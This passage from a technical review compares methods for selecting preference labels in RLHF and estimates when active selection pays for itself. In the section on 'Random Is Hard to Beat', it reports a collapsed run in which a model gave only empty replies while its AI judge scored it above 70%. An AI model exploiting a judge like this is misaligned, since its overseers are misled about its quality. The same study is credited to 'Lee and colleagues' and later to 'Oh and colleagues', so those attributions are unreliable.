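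In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated a simpler task, ranking 100 items. Each item had a hidden value, and a formula turned the difference between two values into the probabilities of a win, loss or tie. Their best method on small and medium budgets, Swiss InfoGain, works like a chess tournament. After each round it estimates the probability $p$ that one item would beat another, and it favours pairings with a large $p(1-p)$, whose results are the least predictable.

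Swiss InfoGain used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairing with a Bradley–Terry model needed more than 17,500 to do better, so the saving was about 86%. Above roughly 15,000 comparisons, a round-robin, which pairs every item with every other, also did better than Swiss InfoGain. But a hundred items form only 4,950 different pairs, so by 17,500 comparisons random pairing had repeated each pair three or four times on average. Predicting choices between answers that nobody has seen yet is a different problem, and the 86% saving may not apply to developers who need to do that.

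### Google DeepMind's tenfold gain

The largest claimed saving comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts. Their algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000. They simulated the human choices with a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback.

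For each prompt, the language model writes 16 answers. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predict which answer would win in every possible pair, and the algorithm requests a label for the pair on which their predictions vary most. Suppose half of the networks give answer A a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%. The variance is 0.16, and a label would show which half is right. If all hundred networks give A a 50% chance, the variance is zero. Swiss InfoGain's $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish pairs the model hasn't learned to judge from pairs on which people are evenly split.

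In one of the paper's examples, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." Choosing two answers at random from 16 similar ones will often produce a pair like the first, and a label on that pair is nearly useless.

Selection accounts for only part of the tenfold gain. In the ordinary method, the starting model wrote all the answers before training. The new algorithm updates the language model after every 64 labels, so each question compares answers from the current model. Asghari and colleagues ran a version that updates in the same way but picks two of the 16 answers at random, which is the fair baseline for judging selection. That version did much better than the ordinary method, and information-directed selection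 improved on it further. They plot this second improvement but don't state how many labels it saves.

They also project that a million labels chosen this way would match a billion ordinary ones. To get there, they fit the curve

$$w(n)=1-0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

to the win rate $w$ after $n$ labels, with $a$ and $b$ as constants, and extend it. The curve for the ordinary method would have to hold for 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used. The tenfold gain is a measurement, but I would not plan a budget around the thousandfold one.

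### Sending only the hard cases to people

A developer can also have an AI model label everything and ask people only about the examples it is likely to have mislabelled. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, did this in four steps.

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and then scores the same pairs. For each pair, the developer looks at how far the labelled winner's reward exceeds the loser's.
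3. If the gap is large, the AI label stays. If it is strongly negative, the label contradicts the general pattern and the method reverses it without asking anyone. People label the doubtful pairs just above that cut-off.
4. A new reward model trains on the trusted AI labels and the human ones, with each human label repeated several times so that the AI labels don't swamp it. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

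On Anthropic-HH, accuracy at predicting human choices rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o alone to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the data. On summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. The gain per human label on Anthropic-HH was 15.9 times the gain from labelling randomly chosen pairs, which implies that the random labels added about one point.

Xu and colleagues then trained language models on the results and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with those of the starting model.

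| Source of the labels | Win rate, Anthropic-HH | Win rate, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeted labels even beat a full set of human labels, probably because the method drops noisy pairs from training. But when the team stopped repeating the human labels and leaving out doubtful AI ones, five rounds of targeted labelling raised accuracy on Anthropic-HH only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. Much of the 15.9 therefore depends on how the method uses the labels, beyond which pairs it selects.

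This kind of routing can miss changes in values. Suppose people have become stricter about sharing medical details since GPT-4o's training. GPT-4o will label those pairs by the old standard, and the reward model will learn that standard and match the labels with high confidence. The method will then class the pairs as easy without sending them to people. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the easy pairs, but it covers less than 0.1% of the data and is meant to catch gross misunderstandings of the task. A developer tracking changes in values would need a much larger random check.

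### Experiments in which random choice did as well

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested active selection on four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. As in the DeepMind experiment, the model being trained wrote the candidate answers, and AI judges supplied the labels. The active method first chose the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write. It then chose pairs of answers to those prompts, taking the pairs with the largest gap in reward, as implied by the model's own probabilities. The random method had the same labelling budget.

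On harmlessness, the team tested three of the models with four judges and ran each combination three times. Active selection had the higher average win rate in six of the twelve combinations, the number expected by chance. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection had the higher average for all three models, at 85.5% versus 78.5%, 85.1% versus 66.4%, and 68.5% versus 65.1%.

Active selection did prevent some breakdowns. When Gemma-2B trained on random pairs, its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. The results varied enormously between runs, and only some collapsed. With active selection, the average changes were +0.1 and −0.4. In one collapsed run, the model ended up giving only empty replies while the judge's estimate of its win rate rose above 70%. Llama 3.2 3B had a similar problem with the weakest judge. Oh and colleagues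 conclude that active selection may make fragile training steadier, but they don't recommend it as a default.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses simulated robots that walk, twirl a pen or find their way through a maze. For each question, an annotator compares two short recordings, and the algorithm can ask 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs. Zhou and Biyik tested five ways of estimating the reward model's uncertainty, each with actively chosen and with randomly chosen questions. When a formula supplied the labels, active selection was significantly better than random selection for three of the five. Their own method, PreferenceEKF, was among the best overall, but active selection did not significantly improve it (p = 0.077).

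Zhou and Biyik then repeated the test with labels from human crowd annotators. No method predicted the choices well, and no active version beat its random counterpart. They think the crowd probably held several different preferences, which a single reward model can't represent. Careless answers could produce the same result, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

Selection can still help when the labels come from people. Zhao and Jun tested their rule, which asks about pairs whose winner is still in doubt, on the existing human labels in Anthropic-HH. Averaged over 50 random splits of the data, models fitted to the pairs this rule selected predicted held-out choices more accurately than models fitted to pairs selected at random or by four other active methods. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while asking about the closest calls started slowly and caught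 up. Zhao and Jun kept the language model frozen and fitted only a weighted sum on top of it, which is close to what a developer does when estimating weights on named dimensions. This is therefore the most relevant positive result here, although the labels had been collected years earlier and each pair had only one.

### Why the results disagree

The variety of the answers seems to matter most. DRTS and the active method of Oh and colleagues both favour pairs with a large gap in quality, but only DRTS beat random choice, and it did so by a wide margin. DRTS chose from answers by 30 models of very different sizes, so its pool included large gaps. Oh and colleagues drew every answer from a single model, whose answers to a prompt tend to be about equally good. They suggest that such a pool is already so informative that random pairs are enough. It may also be too uniform for any selection rule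 to help much.

Variety can't be the whole explanation, since Asghari and colleagues also used a single model and still gained from selection. Their reward model had a separate estimate of its uncertainty, while Oh and colleagues' active method relied on the language model's probabilities, which may predict people's choices poorly.

Oh and colleagues also argue that strong models leave little for selection to improve, because they need only slight steering. This fits their finding that active selection helped their weakest models most. But the models that gained in the two large experiments had 8 and 9 billion parameters, more than any model Oh and colleagues tested, so the strength of the starting model doesn't fully explain these results.

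The best rule also depends on what the labels are for. A single label will go against the majority 45% of the time if people split 55 to 45 over a pair, but only 10% of the time if they split 90 to 10. Fine-tuning treats each label as an example to imitate, so it benefits from clear-cut pairs, which is how Melikidze and colleagues explain the success of their rules. Estimating a weight requires close calls instead, because they provide the most information about it. A developer who adopted DRTS to track values would therefore be using a rule designed for another purpose and would not get its sixfold saving.

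### When selection pays for itself

Selection is worth using if

$$\text{labels saved}\times\text{price per label}\;>\;\text{added computing}+\text{design}+\text{delay}.$$

Oh and colleagues found that each cycle of choosing questions and updating the model took 8.95 seconds with random selection and 180.93 seconds with active selection, or 20.2 times as long. Their table gives this as time per query, but their description of a cycle covers a whole batch. The calculation below assumes one cycle per label, which gives the higher cost. If an hour on the graphics processor costs \$3 (an assumption, like the other prices in this example), the extra 172 seconds cost 14 cents per label.

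Design and delay cost more. Suppose an engineer's time to build and test the selection rule costs \$6,000. Randomly chosen questions can all go out at once, but actively chosen ones have to wait for earlier answers. If there are ten batches and each adds a day's wait at \$300 a day, the delay costs \$3,000. If random selection would need 10,000 labels, the break-even price per label depends on how many of those labels active selection saves.

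| Labels needed with selection | Labels saved | Added cost | Break-even price per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 8,333 | $9,180 | $1.10 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | $9,680 | $1.94 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | $10,280 | $10.28 |
| 10,000 | 0 | $10,430 | None |

The added cost rises as the saving shrinks because the developer has to run the slower cycle for more labels.

If an AI label costs one cent, halving the number of labels saves \$50, but selection costs \$9,680. Even if design and delay were free, computing would cost \$680. Running one cycle per batch of 64 labels would cut computing to about \$11. Selection would then save \$39 before design and delay, which hardly justifies an engineer's time. Generating a wider choice of answers can also cost more than judging them. At a tenth of a cent per answer, 30 answers cost three cents, three times the price of the label.

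If expert labels cost \$20 each, halving the number from 10,000 saves \$100,000, while selection still costs \$9,680. Selection would pay for itself even if it saved only about 520 labels, or 5%. The selected questions may be harder, though. If each takes an expert 30% longer, 5,000 of them cost as much as 6,500 ordinary ones, and the gross saving falls to \$70,000, which is still far more than selection costs.

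Crowdworkers fall in between. At \$1.30 to \$1.55 a label, selection saves money in this example only if it removes well over half of the labels. It is more likely to save money in a programme that repeats its rounds, because the programme pays for the design only once. Over eight rounds, the \$6,000 design cost comes to \$750 a round, and the break-even price for halving the labels drops from \$1.94 to \$0.89.

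The twentyfold increase in computing isn't inevitable either. In the robot experiments, a full run of PreferenceEKF took 12.1 minutes with actively chosen questions and 9.9 with random ones. Those reward models were tiny, but a model with 50 named weights is tiny too. Computing will probably be the smallest of the three overheads for a scheme that tracks values.

The number of labels saved is much harder to predict than any of the prices, so a developer should measure it before committing. In a first round, it could collect 1,000 labels with active selection and 1,000 at random, fit a model to each set, and test both on another 1,000 random labels. If the two models disagree on 15% of the test pairs, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. This test would detect a three-point advantage but might miss a smaller one. The developer could also use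 the random labels to check for bias and missing values, which the scheme requires anyway.

### Savings when values drift

None of these experiments measures what Yeh and colleagues' proposal would save. They test ways of choosing which answers to compare, or which comparisons to send to people, and they treat preferences as fixed. A dynamic sampling scheme also has to choose which values to ask about while the weights on those values are changing. Most of the experiments also used AI judges or formulas, so the preferences behind those labels did not change over time.

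Active selection has a larger advantage when preferences are fixed, because old labels stay useful. Asghari and colleagues project that the advantage of their method grows with the number of labels, from tenfold at 20,000 to a thousandfold at a million. If labels on changing values are useful for about two years, a programme that collects 25,000 a year never has more than 50,000 useful labels, spread over 50 values. Its projected advantage therefore stays near the low end of that range.

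PreferenceEKF comes closest to a method for tracking values that drift. It is a Kalman filter, which updates its estimates after every label and can allow for weights that change between labels, much as the allocation formula adds a drift variance each round. Zhou and Biyik set the assumed drift to 0.0001, mainly to stop the model from fitting early answers too closely. Much higher settings prevented it from learning at all. They never tested the filter on an annotator whose preferences changed, so the experiment doesn't show how well it tracks real drift.

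A direct test would run two labelling programmes side by side for several rounds, with equal budgets. One would divide its labels equally among the values, and the other would concentrate them on the values that seemed most important or fastest-changing. Both would then need checking against a much larger sample. At 2,000 comparisons per value, checking all 50 values would take 100,000 labels a round, which may be why a developer would prefer to start with ten values.

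A cheaper trial could use old survey data instead of buying new labels. A researcher could take the General Social Survey, reveal only the answers that each programme would have paid for in a given year, and compare the resulting estimates with those from the full sample. This would give a first estimate of the saving. It would also show whether concentrating on fast-changing attitudes finds real shifts sooner, and how often it misses a change in an attitude that had been stable for years. It would not show how people's judgments of AI answers change.
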